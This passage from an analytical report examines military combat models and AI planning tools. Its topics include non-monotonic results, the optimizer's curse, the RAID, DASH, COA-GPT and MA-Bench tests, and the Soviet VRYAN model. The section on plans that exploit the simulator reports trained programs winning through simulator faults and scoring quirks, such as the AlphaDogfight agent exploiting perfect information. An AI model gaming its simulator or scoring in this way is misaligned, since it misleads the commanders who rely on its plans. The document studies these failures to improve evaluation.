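Errors that differ between plans do less harm if the staff knows which plan the errors favour. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, describes JANUS, a combat simulation in which new weapons work as advertised. If an exotic weapon does badly even there, the army can reject it, since it would do worse in real combat. If it does well, the army still doesn't know whether to buy it. Similarly, software that leaves out the confusion of moving at night will overrate the ford. If the ford had still scored below the bridge, the staff could have rejected it. But it scored higher, 0.75 to 0.60, so the staff can't tell from the scores which plan is better.

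### When more strength gives a worse result

The 1997 article grew out of a RAND report of the same name, in which Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) showed that even a very simple model can be non-monotonic. Their model combines Lanchester's square law with rules for calling up reserves and withdrawing. In it, a small, effective Blue force faces a larger, less effective Red one. *Reducing Non-Monotonicities in Combat Models* (Vinyard, 2001), a thesis by a US Marine officer, gives the numbers.

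| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Losses per time step | 1 for every 2,048 Red soldiers | 1 for every 512 Blue soldiers |
| Calls for a reserve when | Red outnumbers it by 4 to 1 or more, or it falls below 80% of its starting strength | it outnumbers Blue by 2.5 to 1 or less, or it falls below 80% of its starting strength |
| Withdraws when | Red outnumbers it by 10 to 1 or more, or it falls below 70% of its starting strength | it outnumbers Blue by 1.5 to 1 or less, or it falls below 70% of its starting strength |
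| Reserves | up to five blocks of 300, each arriving 70 steps after the call | the same |

The model contains no chance events. At each step it subtracts the losses, adds any reserves that have arrived and checks the triggers. The side that withdraws loses.

If Blue starts with 150 soldiers, it calls for help when it has fewer than 120 left and withdraws when it has fewer than 105. The rules give these results for three sizes of Red force.

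| Red's starting strength | Blue calls for its reserve | What happens next | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | step 143, on falling below 120 | 300 soldiers arrive at step 213, when Blue has 106 left | Blue |
| 500 | step 128, on falling below 120 | Blue falls below 105 at step 195 and withdraws, three steps before its reserve is due | Red |
| 550 | step 65, when Red's advantage reaches 4 to 1 | 300 soldiers arrive at step 135, when Blue has 115 left | Blue |

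With 500 soldiers, Red wears Blue down fast enough to win before help comes. With 550, Red outnumbers Blue 4 to 1 early in the battle, so Blue calls for its reserve 63 steps sooner. When the reserve arrives, Red outnumbers Blue by only about 1.2 to 1 and withdraws. Even 10 more soldiers can change the result, since Red wins with 510 and loses with 520. A large enough increase does help, because Blue withdraws at once if Red starts with 1,500.

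A staff using this model to decide whether Red would benefit from another company could get either answer, but only in some ranges of starting strength. Vinyard reports that when Blue starts with 900 soldiers, Red begins to win at about 2,800 and keeps winning as it grows. When Blue starts with 450, the winner switches back and forth many times as Red grows from 700 to 1,800.

Critics replied that the rules were foolish, because no sensible commander would retreat three steps before 300 fresh troops arrived. Vinyard recounts that one critic, Cooper, changed the withdrawal rule so that each side counted its reserves as well as the troops already fighting, and the reversals disappeared from the part of the model he examined. With that rule, Blue in the table above would have held on against 500 and won all three battles. Huber and Tolk got a similar improvement by basing decisions on the mission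 instead of fixed ratios.

These repairs show that the reversals came from crude decision rules, but larger models don't necessarily have better ones. Dewar and colleagues found that larger, more complex models could also produce such reversals. In 2000 another group reported non-monotonic results from Vector-in-Command, a US Army model, after confirming that its code and data were correct.

Early studies had varied only one or two of the model's 18 inputs. Vinyard grouped them into nine matching pairs, such as the two starting strengths or the two reserve delays. For each pair he drew 16 maps of which side wins, each with different values for the other 16 inputs. Reversals appeared in 78 of the 144 maps. They appeared in every map of starting strengths or reserve delays, but in none of the maps of withdrawal triggers.

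He then let some inputs vary at random from run to run and fought each battle 1,000 times, so that the maps showed Red's chance of winning. This usually made the results much less non-monotonic. When the rates at which soldiers hit each other varied, his measure of non-monotonicity fell by four orders of magnitude on average. But some combinations of random inputs raised it by two orders of magnitude. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, had also found that the results depend on where modellers add randomness and how much they add.

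Smoothing the results with randomness makes sense when an abrupt change in outcome comes from false precision. No staff knows a battle's timing to within three steps, so it is reasonable for Red to win some of those runs and lose others. But randomness doesn't correct a bad rule. If Blue retreats in a third of the runs just before its reserve arrives, the average still includes a mistake that a real commander would probably avoid. A 2003 review, *‘Structural Variance’ or ‘Non-Monotonicity’ effects in combat models*, notes that random features also make results more variable, so analysts have to design their experiments more carefully to detect a real difference between plans.

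A staff can check for the problem without understanding the model's code by rerunning each plan with its own side 5% stronger and then 10% stronger. If a result gets worse by more than sampling error would explain, the staff has no reason to trust a narrow lead for any plan in that part of the model.

### The optimizer's curse

A model will tend to overestimate the value of the plan it recommends, even if its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this in *The optimizer's curse* for decisions where people take the estimates at face value and pick the highest. An option can score highest because it is good or because the error in its estimate was favourable, and picking the top score selects for both.

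Suppose several plans are equally good, and their scores carry independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the top plan |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 1,000 | 32.4 points |

If every plan has a true value of 60, the top score among 1,000 will be about 92. Choosing the top-scoring plan does no harm in itself, because the others are equally good. But its inflated score misleads a commander who compares it with an option that was not picked from many by its score. Suppose the staff writes one plan by hand with a true value of 70, and its score carries the same kind of error. The program's top plan will usually appear more than 20 points better, although it is 10 points worse. A commander deciding whether to attack at all faces the same distortion.

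Real plans differ in quality, which reduces the overestimate. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values. Their original figures contained an error that made the overestimate seem to shrink too quickly, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The corrected results for errors of 10 points are as follows.

| True gap between neighbouring plans | Average overestimate of the chosen plan | Chance of choosing the best plan |
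|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 8.5 points | 33% |
| 10 points | 5.4 points | 73% |
| 20 points | 2.1 points | 92% |
| 30 points | 0.7 points | 98% |

When the plans' outcomes are far apart, the model still ranks them correctly despite large errors. When the gap is about the size of a typical error, the staff picks the wrong plan roughly one time in four, and it still overestimates how well whichever plan it picks will do.

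Errors shared by all the plans don't add to the curse, because they can't help one plan beat another. If a plan ranked first because of lucky random draws, a fresh set of runs for that plan will give it a score that isn't inflated by that luck, but those runs will repeat any error in the model.

The remedy Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian, which here means combining each score with what the staff knew about such plans beforehand. In the simplest version, the staff pulls every score towards the average for plans of that kind:

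adjusted score = average + w × (score − average)

w = V ÷ (V + E)

V is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the plans' true scores, and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose the true scores average 60, with a standard deviation of 10. The model gives a novel plan a score of 90, but its typical error on such a plan is 20 points. Then w is 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2, and the adjusted score is 60 + 0.2 × (90 − 60) = 66. A familiar plan scores 80 with a typical error of 5 points, so w is 0.8 and the adjusted score is 76, which puts it ahead of the novel plan.

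If all the plans had the same typical error, E, the adjustment would lower the winner's score without changing the order. It matters for ranking when some plans take the model further than others from conditions anyone has tested. E is hard to estimate because few combat models have a record of past errors, so a staff would often have to guess how much to discount each plan's score.

### Plans that exploit the simulator

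The curse arises from random errors. A search program can also exploit a specific fault in the simulator, and it is more likely to do so when it tries more plans. Suppose one in 1,000 possible plans benefits from such a fault. A staff that writes three plans without knowing about the fault has a 0.3% chance of including one that benefits. A program that tries 4,500 plans, as the Swedish search for platoon positions did, has about a 99% chance of trying at least one, and it will tend to keep that plan because it scores well.

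In August 2020 DARPA staged the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat contest. The winning program, made by Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the program won all five rounds with a hyper-aggressive strategy, and that the pilot never fired a shot.

The simulator suited that strategy. Aviation Week's *DARPA* explains that the program had perfect information about both aircraft, which let it exploit its very precise control. An aircraft did damage by keeping a narrow cone, 3,000 feet long, pointed at its opponent, with no gun to aim and fire. The Aviationist's *Let’s Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020) adds that the program was vulnerable in situations it had not encountered, such as a fight against two opponents.

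The program learned to win a simulated contest, and its tactics might not work with a real gun and imperfect sensors. DARPA has since flown trained programs in a modified F-16, where pilots can find out which tactics depend on the simulator, but commanders can't test a river crossing this way.

The same question arises about whole plans. Chance, Pender and colleagues trained a program to play Red in a British research project, described in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*. Red had to destroy armoured units before they captured two bridges. The program's plan won 91% of the simulated campaigns, compared with 27% for a plan written by a person.

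Red's aircraft learned to wait at the edge of Blue's air defences until all of them could attack together. This is a sensible tactic, but the simulator doesn't model fuel, fatigue or morale, so the 91% may partly reflect an unrealistic ability to wait without burning fuel or tiring the crews. Chance and colleagues acknowledge that a real Red commander might find the plan's risks unacceptable. They recommend that Blue treat the plan as a threat to prepare for, which is safer than treating the 91% as a forecast.

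The scoring can also be at fault. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained programs to plan attacks on air defences in AFSIM, the US simulation. They warn that changing what earns points can alter the programs' behaviour drastically and unexpectedly. They also note that air forces have flown few real missions of this kind and that nearly all succeeded. Analysts therefore have little evidence of failure to help them spot a plan that works only in the simulator. The quickest check is probably for someone who knows what the simulator leaves out to watch a replay of the top plan and work out why it wins.

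### Testing plans across assumptions

If a staff can't trust any single set of assumptions, it can score each plan under many. Paul Davis of RAND, a co-author of the "base of sand" paper, calls this exploratory analysis. Robust decision making is based on choosing a plan that does acceptably under most of those sets.

Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, gives examples of rankings that went wrong because analysts relied on one standard scenario. In the late 1970s, many analysts recommended eliminating the US Army's light divisions because mechanised divisions were more cost-effective in simulated wars in central Europe. The ranking may well have been right for a war there, but it was a poor guide to what the army would need elsewhere.

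At the river, the staff might test its three plans under four sets of assumptions. The weights are the staff's own estimates of how likely each set is, and the other figures are chances of success.

| Assumptions | Weight | Bridge | Ford | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The staff's original figures | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| The feint has only an even chance of working | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
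| The river is higher than expected | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Red has a second reserve | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.58** | **0.72** | **0.79** |
| **Worst case** | | **0.35** | **0.55** | **0.40** |

The downstream crossing has the highest average. But a commander who wants at least an even chance of success would get it from the ford under all four sets of assumptions, and from the downstream crossing under only two. The ford is also never more than 0.15 behind the best plan for the situation, while the downstream crossing can be 0.27 behind.

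Choosing the ford lowers the average chance of success by 0.07, so a commander who trusts the weights should cross downstream. The reason to choose the ford is doubt about the weights, and the table shows how much doubt is needed. The downstream plan does worse than the ford when the feint is weak or Red has a second reserve. If those two cases are equally likely, the ford has the better average once their combined probability exceeds about 39%. The staff estimate it at 20%. An intelligence officer can't say whether the true figure is 20% or 25%, but may have a useful opinion on whether it could be 40%.

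Counting the cases in which a plan gives an acceptable result requires no explicit weights, but the way the staff divide the cases still weights them implicitly. If the staff split "Red has a second reserve" into two rows, one for tanks and one for infantry, the downstream plan would fail in three cases out of five, although nothing about the enemy had changed.

The main drawback of testing several sets of assumptions is the time it takes. With 100 runs per plan and one second per run, three plans take five minutes under one set and 20 minutes under four. Ten uncertain inputs with three possible values each would give 59,049 sets, which would take 205 days on one computer. Vinyard faced the same problem with 16 inputs and used Latin hypercube sampling, a method that spreads a small number of sets evenly across the range of every input. Sixteen sets would take the staff 80 minutes, or 20 if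 it cut the runs to 25 per plan. Each chance of success would then be uncertain by up to 10 percentage points, which is too rough to separate close plans but enough to reveal a plan whose chance of success falls sharply. Davis argues that this kind of exploration requires simple, fast models with few variables, but he warns that leaving out detail can make a simple model wrong.

Varying a model's inputs can't show the effect of a factor the model leaves out. Davis distinguishes uncertainty about a model's numbers from uncertainty about its structure, and thinks the second is worse. No choice of loss rates would have made the Gulf War models project a mass surrender. When a plan looks robust across a thousand settings, every one of those tests may have left out the same possibility.

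Davis suggests widening the list with human players, who are still good at inventing an opponent's tricks, and with computers, to generate options that people overlook. In one study of long-range strikes, a program that combined options mechanically produced important ones that his team had missed.

He also recommends building more than one model of the enemy's thinking. In 1990 US intelligence was so sure of its view of Saddam Hussein that it discounted an invasion of Kuwait. Davis and a colleague built alternative models of Saddam, and he reports that one proved right about both the invasion and Saddam's behaviour afterwards. Nobody could have known beforehand which model to believe, but a planner who had seen both would have had a reason to prepare for an invasion.

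## How have planning programs done in timed tests against human staffs?

Staffs also misjudge battles, so a program with a flawed combat model may still be worth having if the officers it would assist do worse in the same amount of time. Since 2005, several US military organisations have tried to find out whether they do, using simulations, a computer game and training exercises.

### RAID against a four-person staff

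DARPA ran the most carefully controlled of these tests in 2005 with its RAID program. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments. In each game a Blue commander led 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles through part of a simulated city, on missions such as protecting four buildings or rescuing a downed aircrew. Five experienced wargamers played Red, with 20 teams of insurgents, and could use any tactics. Each game lasted about two hours, and every 15 minutes the organisers paused it to give the commander a new projection of the next 30 minutes. The projection showed where the enemy would probably go and how Blue could respond.

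RAID produced the projection in half the games, and a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts produced it in the other half. The same commander played each starting position once with RAID and once with the staff, several days apart and in varying order. The Red players did not know whether they were facing RAID or the staff, and said afterwards that they could not tell.

Commanders scored higher with RAID than with the staff in 11 of the 18 pairs of games. In the second experiment, which had nine pairs, they averaged 75.5 points with RAID and 72.3 with the staff.

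Either result could be due to chance. If RAID and the staff were equally likely to win each pair, RAID would still win 11 or more of the 18 about 24% of the time. It would have needed 13 wins to bring that figure below the usual 5% threshold. Ownby and Kott report a statistical significance of 81% for the difference in averages, which presumably means that a gap that large in RAID's favour would occur by chance nearly one time in five. They also give a standard deviation of 10 points. If that describes the differences within pairs, the true average difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 points in the staff's favour to 11 points in RAID's.

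DARPA only wanted a commander with RAID to match one with a larger staff. A draw would have been a useful result because RAID replaced four experienced people, but a range that wide doesn't establish a draw either. The practical case for RAID is somewhat stronger than its scores imply, because commanders at this level don't normally have a staff to advise them during a fight, and many would have no help without it.

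RAID's clearest advantage was in predicting where the enemy would go. The staff's predictions were, on average, twice as far off. In some games RAID predicted the positions of 19 of the 20 Red teams to within one building. RAID and the staff generally identified the same demoralised Red teams, but RAID did so 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one game RAID labelled a Red team on Blue's flank as cowardly, the commander chose not to reinforce that flank, and the team never attacked.

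Deception was harder to detect. Red attempted nine feints, of which RAID identified four and the staff three. A difference of one feint is too small to show that either was better. RAID's result is also hard to interpret because Ownby and Kott give no count of false alarms, and a program that flagged every Red movement as a feint would identify all nine.

The staff in the river case gave its own feint a 0.95 chance of working. The experts in DARPA's test missed six of nine feints, a rate of 0.67, even though they were watching every enemy unit. An enemy can miss a feint without sending its reserve to the wrong place, and an enemy who sees less may be easier to fool. Still, a staff with no better evidence would have trouble defending an estimate of 0.95.

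Both sides could see every unit throughout, an advantage for a program that can track 38 teams at once. In interviews afterwards, the human staff and players said that RAID kept track of all the teams, even when a single event might have distracted a person. RAID's developers had also studied how both sides fought in the same simulation.

The rules required commanders to follow RAID's general recommendations and to deviate only as needed to carry them out. This makes the scores a cleaner test of the recommendations, but the scores don't show how commanders would do if they could reject advice they disliked. RAID also supplied both a prediction and a plan, so the scores can't show which one helped.

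### With most of the enemy hidden

In later tests, Blue no longer had a full view of the Red force. The organisers told Blue the starting positions of only about 20% to 25% of it. After that, Blue received only what its soldiers and sensors would have seen, some of it wrong. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, compared how accurately RAID and human staffs estimated enemy positions. RAID placed 60% of its estimates within 76 metres of the true position, while the staffs placed 60% of theirs within 115 metres. About 34% of RAID's estimates and 10% of the staffs' were within 50 metres.

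These figures concern the enemy's position at that moment, not his position half an hour later. Kott and Milks deliberately left out the part of RAID that predicts enemy actions, and they don't report who won the games. So the tests in which nothing was hidden provide better evidence on RAID's predictions.

The researchers measured error by drawing a circle around every estimated position and enlarging all the circles together until they contained half of the enemy's actual positions. The radius at that point was the error. Red typically had 20 teams, so the score depended on the ten closest to an estimate. Blue had learned the positions of four or five teams before the battle began, and those were probably among the ten. The other ten could be much farther from any estimate without affecting the score, although an ambush is more likely to come from one of them. Kott and Milks acknowledge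 that the measure covers only the best half, and that counting 60% of the positions could lead to significantly different conclusions.

This measure does not penalize false positions. A program that marked 40 possible hiding places for 20 teams would tend to get a smaller radius than one that marked 20, even though its map would be less useful to a commander.

The recording method may also have put the staffs at a disadvantage. RAID's estimates were logged every minute, while the staffs entered new ones about every 15 minutes, long enough for a team on foot to walk a kilometre.

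### Using experts as the standard

Kott and Milks wrote their paper mainly to argue for a different way of validating programs like RAID. Let S be the true situation, S′ the program's estimate and S″ the estimate of human experts who have the same information. An ordinary validation test sets a largest acceptable error, δ, and requires that

|S − S′| < δ

in a large enough share of cases. Kott and Milks would require instead that

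|S − S′| < |S − S″|

so the program passes if it is closer to the truth than the experts often enough. Researchers still need to know the truth, but the experts' error replaces the fixed limit.

Kott and Milks argue that a program's error also depends on the information it receives, which a clever enemy or a poor scout can spoil. For example, a program might be off by 60 metres against a careless enemy and by 400 metres against a skilful one. With a limit of 100 metres, the same software would pass the first test and fail the second. If experts in the same two battles were off by 90 and 430 metres, the program would beat them by 30 metres both times. Kott and Milks also found very few real battles for which anyone knew the enemy's positions accurately enough to set up an ordinary test.

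Comparing a program with a staff is a reasonable way to choose between them, but a commander can't judge from it whether either is good enough to act on. For example, if he sends a company down a street because the map shows it is clear, an error of 400 metres is little better than one of 430.

The argument also depends on the program and the experts reaching nearly the same estimate when given the same misleading information. An enemy who had studied the program might find a trick that works against it but not against an experienced sergeant. RAID's tests were unlikely to reveal such a weakness, because the Red players never knew when they were facing the program. Matching the experts is also a lower standard if they are tired, badly briefed or new to the problem, which became an issue in the Air Force's tests twenty years later.

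### LG-RAID on a training range

*Embedded Simulation to Prevent Tactical Surprise and Improve Soldier Performance* (Stevens, Eifert and colleagues, 2015) describes a field exercise at Fort Dix, New Jersey, where the Army later tried LG-RAID, the version of the software built on Linguistic Geometry. Over five days, soldiers carried out a reconnaissance, an attack and a hasty defence, and protected a supply route. Live actors played the enemy, alongside some simulated units. The software updated its projection as position reports came in, and it sent a warning to leaders' handheld devices when their soldiers approached a predicted enemy location.

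Stevens and colleagues did not compare these soldiers with others who lacked the software. They relied on a questionnaire that 11 soldiers answered, with average scores out of five of 3.82 for soldier effectiveness, 3.91 for situational awareness and 4.27 for prevention of tactical surprise. The questions measured less than these labels suggest. For prevention of surprise, soldiers were asked whether the estimated threat's location was easy to understand, so a soldier could give the display full marks and still be surprised by a threat somewhere else.

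The exercise used live opponents on the range, so the researchers could have counted how many warnings were right and how many times soldiers met the enemy without being warned. They report neither count, though they planned a more objective measure of performance for the next exercise. Two of the paper's authors, including Boris Stilman, worked for the company that develops LG-RAID.

The exercise did expose a communications problem that wouldn't arise in a conference room. The radios couldn't reliably reach the command post, and soldiers who moved deeper into the woods lost contact with the commander's vehicle, where the software ran its calculations. Their devices then used the last projection they had received. In a fast fight, a 20-minute-old projection can be worse than none if the reader thinks it is current.

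### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-known recent comparisons come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At two-week events in Las vegas, software companies build tools alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the first of the three rounds in 2025 covered identifying possible actions against a given object, the second covered matching weapons to targets, and the third covered writing whole courses of action.

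Major General Robert Claude said that in DASH-2, held in July, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated this as a 400-fold gain in plans per second. Comparing only the time taken gives a 120-fold gain. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the DASH series, told DefenseScoop the gain was sixteen-fold. The officials were evidently timing different things, so none of these figures can reliably predict how much time a headquarters would save.

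Claude added that some of the machines' plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as leaving out the right kind of sensor for the weather. In the more favourable official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, since the people made mistakes too. The battle managers were working with Army, Navy, space and cyber systems, and one told DefenseScoop, in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment.

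Even at equal error rates, planning programs can be riskier to use than human staffs because they produce more options, which leaves more invalid ones for someone to find. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and the Air Force estimated that a single correction would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 options contains about 90 invalid ones. The tools ranked their options, so the validity of the top few matters more than the overall rate, but the published accounts give only the overall rate.

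DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable" and "tactically valid", compared with 48% of the people's plans. The tools could write a plan in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The organisers said they saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI output).

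Ohlund warned against reading too much into the comparison. He told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*) that the organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but some problems concerned electronic warfare or a disabled ship drifting at sea. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The real networks and weapons data are classified, so everyone used unfamiliar substitutes. The organisers also put the operators under stress, giving them an hour to solve the problems.

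People and tools received the same briefing, about 20 pages that included spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Under pressure, the operators often forgot or misremembered it. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the data and text into a form its software could use. This is probably the most important caveat, because it suggests that part of the 49-point gap came from a difference in preparation. Operators with a searchable version of the same data might have avoided many of their mistakes. That would still be a reason to give operators better software, but not necessarily software that writes the plan.

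Singling out the best tool also tends to overstate its reliability, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose all seven teams' tools produced valid plans 85% of the time, and judges checked 30 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores would average about 93% by luck alone. Such luck can't explain most of the gap, but the comparison should still have been between the average tool and the average crew, or the best tool and the best crew, and the published accounts give neither.

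In this test, a plan counted as valid if somebody judged it workable under the scenario's rules. The accounts leave out who the judges were and whether they knew which plans came from software. The simulation didn't fully include weather, which had caused problems for some tools in DASH-2, and the organisers announced closed airfields and delays manually. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the tools' output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. This is compatible with 97% validity, because a valid plan can still need improving or be much worse than another valid plan.

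According to Ohlund, none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use. In the Air Force's framework, writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps, got each one right 97% of the time and made independent errors, it would get the whole chain right about 67% of the time.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* describes a May 2026 event in which the Air Force began linking tools from different companies, so that one identified objects, another matched weapons to them and a third wrote courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and completed five or six in that time with the software. This five- or six-fold gain is far smaller than 400-fold, but it is probably closer to what a headquarters would notice, because it covers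 the whole job, including the parts people still did. Ohlund said the analysis was continuing, and he did not say what share of the plans were valid.

The Air Force described another round in September 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that Ohlund now wanted problems that have no perfect answer and require people to weigh trade-offs. A pass-or-fail score would be less informative for such problems. Judges would have to decide which of several workable plans was better, which a commander needs to know more than whether a plan passes. Neither Henley's article nor *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) compares the validity of human and machine plans.

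### COA-GPT in a game and in the field

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested the Army's language-model planner of the same name by playing out its plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Blue had 16 units and had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 Red units and take an objective on the far side. As a side effect of the choice of game, the enemy was predictable. Red's ground units moved to fixed positions covering the crossings, its aircraft flew a set patrol, and COA-GPT received the starting coordinates of every Red unit.

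The researchers had each version of COA-GPT write five plans and ran each plan ten times. They compared the results with those of an expert who played the scenario 15 times and those of earlier programs trained on it by reinforcement learning. Even without human feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT had a higher average score than the earlier programs. The best version's average was 3.4% below the expert's.

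A gap of 3.4% is too small to interpret with so few plans. StarCraft II involves little chance, so ten runs of one plan produce nearly the same result, and 50 runs amount to little more than five independent trials. The best results also came after a person had supplied a large part of the plan by telling the program what to change. The person first told it to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, then to give one bridge to the scout alone and send the other ground units in two groups towards the enemy's artillery.

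Two plans could get the same score even if one lost far more units, a difference a commander would care about. Blue gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each Red unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its own units lost or for retreating across a bridge. Suppose one plan gets all 16 units across, destroys all 17 Red units and loses eight. Another gets 14 across, destroys 15 and loses four. Both score 250, although the first loses twice as many units. On average, COA-GPT's plans lost more units than the expert or the earlier programs did.

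Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's losses came from giving each unit a single order to follow from start to finish, while the expert steered his units throughout the battle. The program might have lost fewer units if it could have issued new orders. This difference also means the test compared a plan with a person playing a game. COA-GPT wrote its plans in seconds, but nobody timed the expert, or a staff, writing one.

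Soldiers tried a newer version at Project Convergence Capstone 6, an Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. Leaders could draw their intentions on a shared map instead of typing them. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), an announcement published midway through the exercise, describes the aims of cutting planning from days or hours to seconds and refining the software with soldiers' feedback. It gives no results on the quality of the plans.

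### What current language models leave out

The game test used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, so it is a poor guide to what newer models can do. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty newer models on mission analysis. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, the main contractor for Thunderforge. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Military planners had listed 1,257 things that the briefs for the ten crises should contain or avoid, and another language model marked the briefs against that list.

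The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that the model had to infer. About 60% of the failures were omissions. The models did worst at identifying what the commander still needed to know, scoring 31%. In the river case, a brief with that weakness might omit the fact that nobody knows whether the enemy will believe the feint, and the 0.95 would go into the projection unquestioned.

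Each brief also contained three to five of the mistakes the planners had listed, such as treating a tentative judgement as confirmed fact. One model's content filter cut off every brief on one crisis and four of the five on another, mid-sentence and without explanation. A staff with an hour to plan would need to know about this beforehand.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not ask human staffs to write briefs, so these scores don't show whether officers under the same conditions would have done better than 62%. To check the marking, they had four planners mark a sample of items. The planners' agreement with one another was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The automatic marker agreed with the planners' majority at least as well as the planners agreed with one another, which supports the marking. But the planners' disagreement also shows how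 far experts can differ about whether a piece of planning is adequate, so the 97% and 48% from DASH-3 might have been different with other judges.

### What each test measured

None of these tests has produced a published comparison of a program's projections with the results of a real battle or live exercise.

| Test | Compared with | Main measure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID, 2005 | four-person staff | battle score; enemy positions up to 30 minutes ahead | simulated result |
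| RAID, partial information | human staff | present enemy positions | simulated result |
| LG-RAID, Fort Dix | no comparison group | answers from 11 soldiers | users' opinions after a live exercise |
| DASH-2, 2025 | battle managers | speed and validity of weapon choices | judged validity |
| DASH-3, 2025 | US, Canadian and British operators | speed and validity of plans | judged validity |
| Linked tools, May 2026 | the same team without the tools | taskings completed in an hour | speed only |
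| COA-GPT, StarCraft II | one expert player and earlier programs | game score and losses | simulated result |
| COA-GPT, Fort Irwin | none reported | none reported | no published result |
| MA-Bench, 2026 | planners' list of requirements | content of mission analysis briefs | judged validity |

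## Can computers project how governments will act in a crisis?

If a brigade gets across a river, the enemy's government still has to decide how to respond. It might ask for a ceasefire, send more troops or threaten a nuclear strike. Planning programs such as COA-GPT leave this decision out because their simulations end when the fighting does. Since the 1970s, people have tried to project such decisions by scoring the balance of power, by simulating bargaining among officials and, most recently, by having language models play heads of government.

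### VRYAN

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer model to warn of an American nuclear attack. It was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest public description is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was partly declassified in 2015.

The model went into use in 1979. It held about 40,000 weighted items on military, economic and political strength, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet specialists believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The program combined these data into one rating of Soviet power, on a scale where the United States always scored 100. The Politburo,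 the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received the results every month.

| Soviet rating | How the KGB read it |
|---|---|
| 70 | a desirable margin |
| 60 | safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | the model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | critical threshold, below which the country would be dangerously inferior |

Because the American score was fixed, the Soviet rating could fall without the Soviet Union losing any power. If Soviet power had stayed the same while American power grew by a third, a Soviet rating of 60 would have dropped to 45.

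The rating measured relative strength, but the KGB used it to judge American intentions. Its analysts assumed from the start that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, and adding up warheads, labour and currency reserves could not test that assumption. Even an accurate rating could therefore mislead them about the danger of an attack. The United States was not planning a surprise attack, although the Advisory Board thought that an accurate model would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable. The Board estimated that after such an attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their objectives required.

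Fear affected the data as well as the assumption. Soviet intelligence went on alert in 1981 and began a worldwide search for signs of American preparations, according to a history published by the CIA (1997), which judges the Soviet fears to have been largely genuine. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later said that officers abroad sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. It is unclear whether those reports reached the computer.

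It is also unclear how much the Politburo relied on the model. One partly blacked-out passage in the review mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the rating falling below 40. But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans. The board suspected that a single number appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

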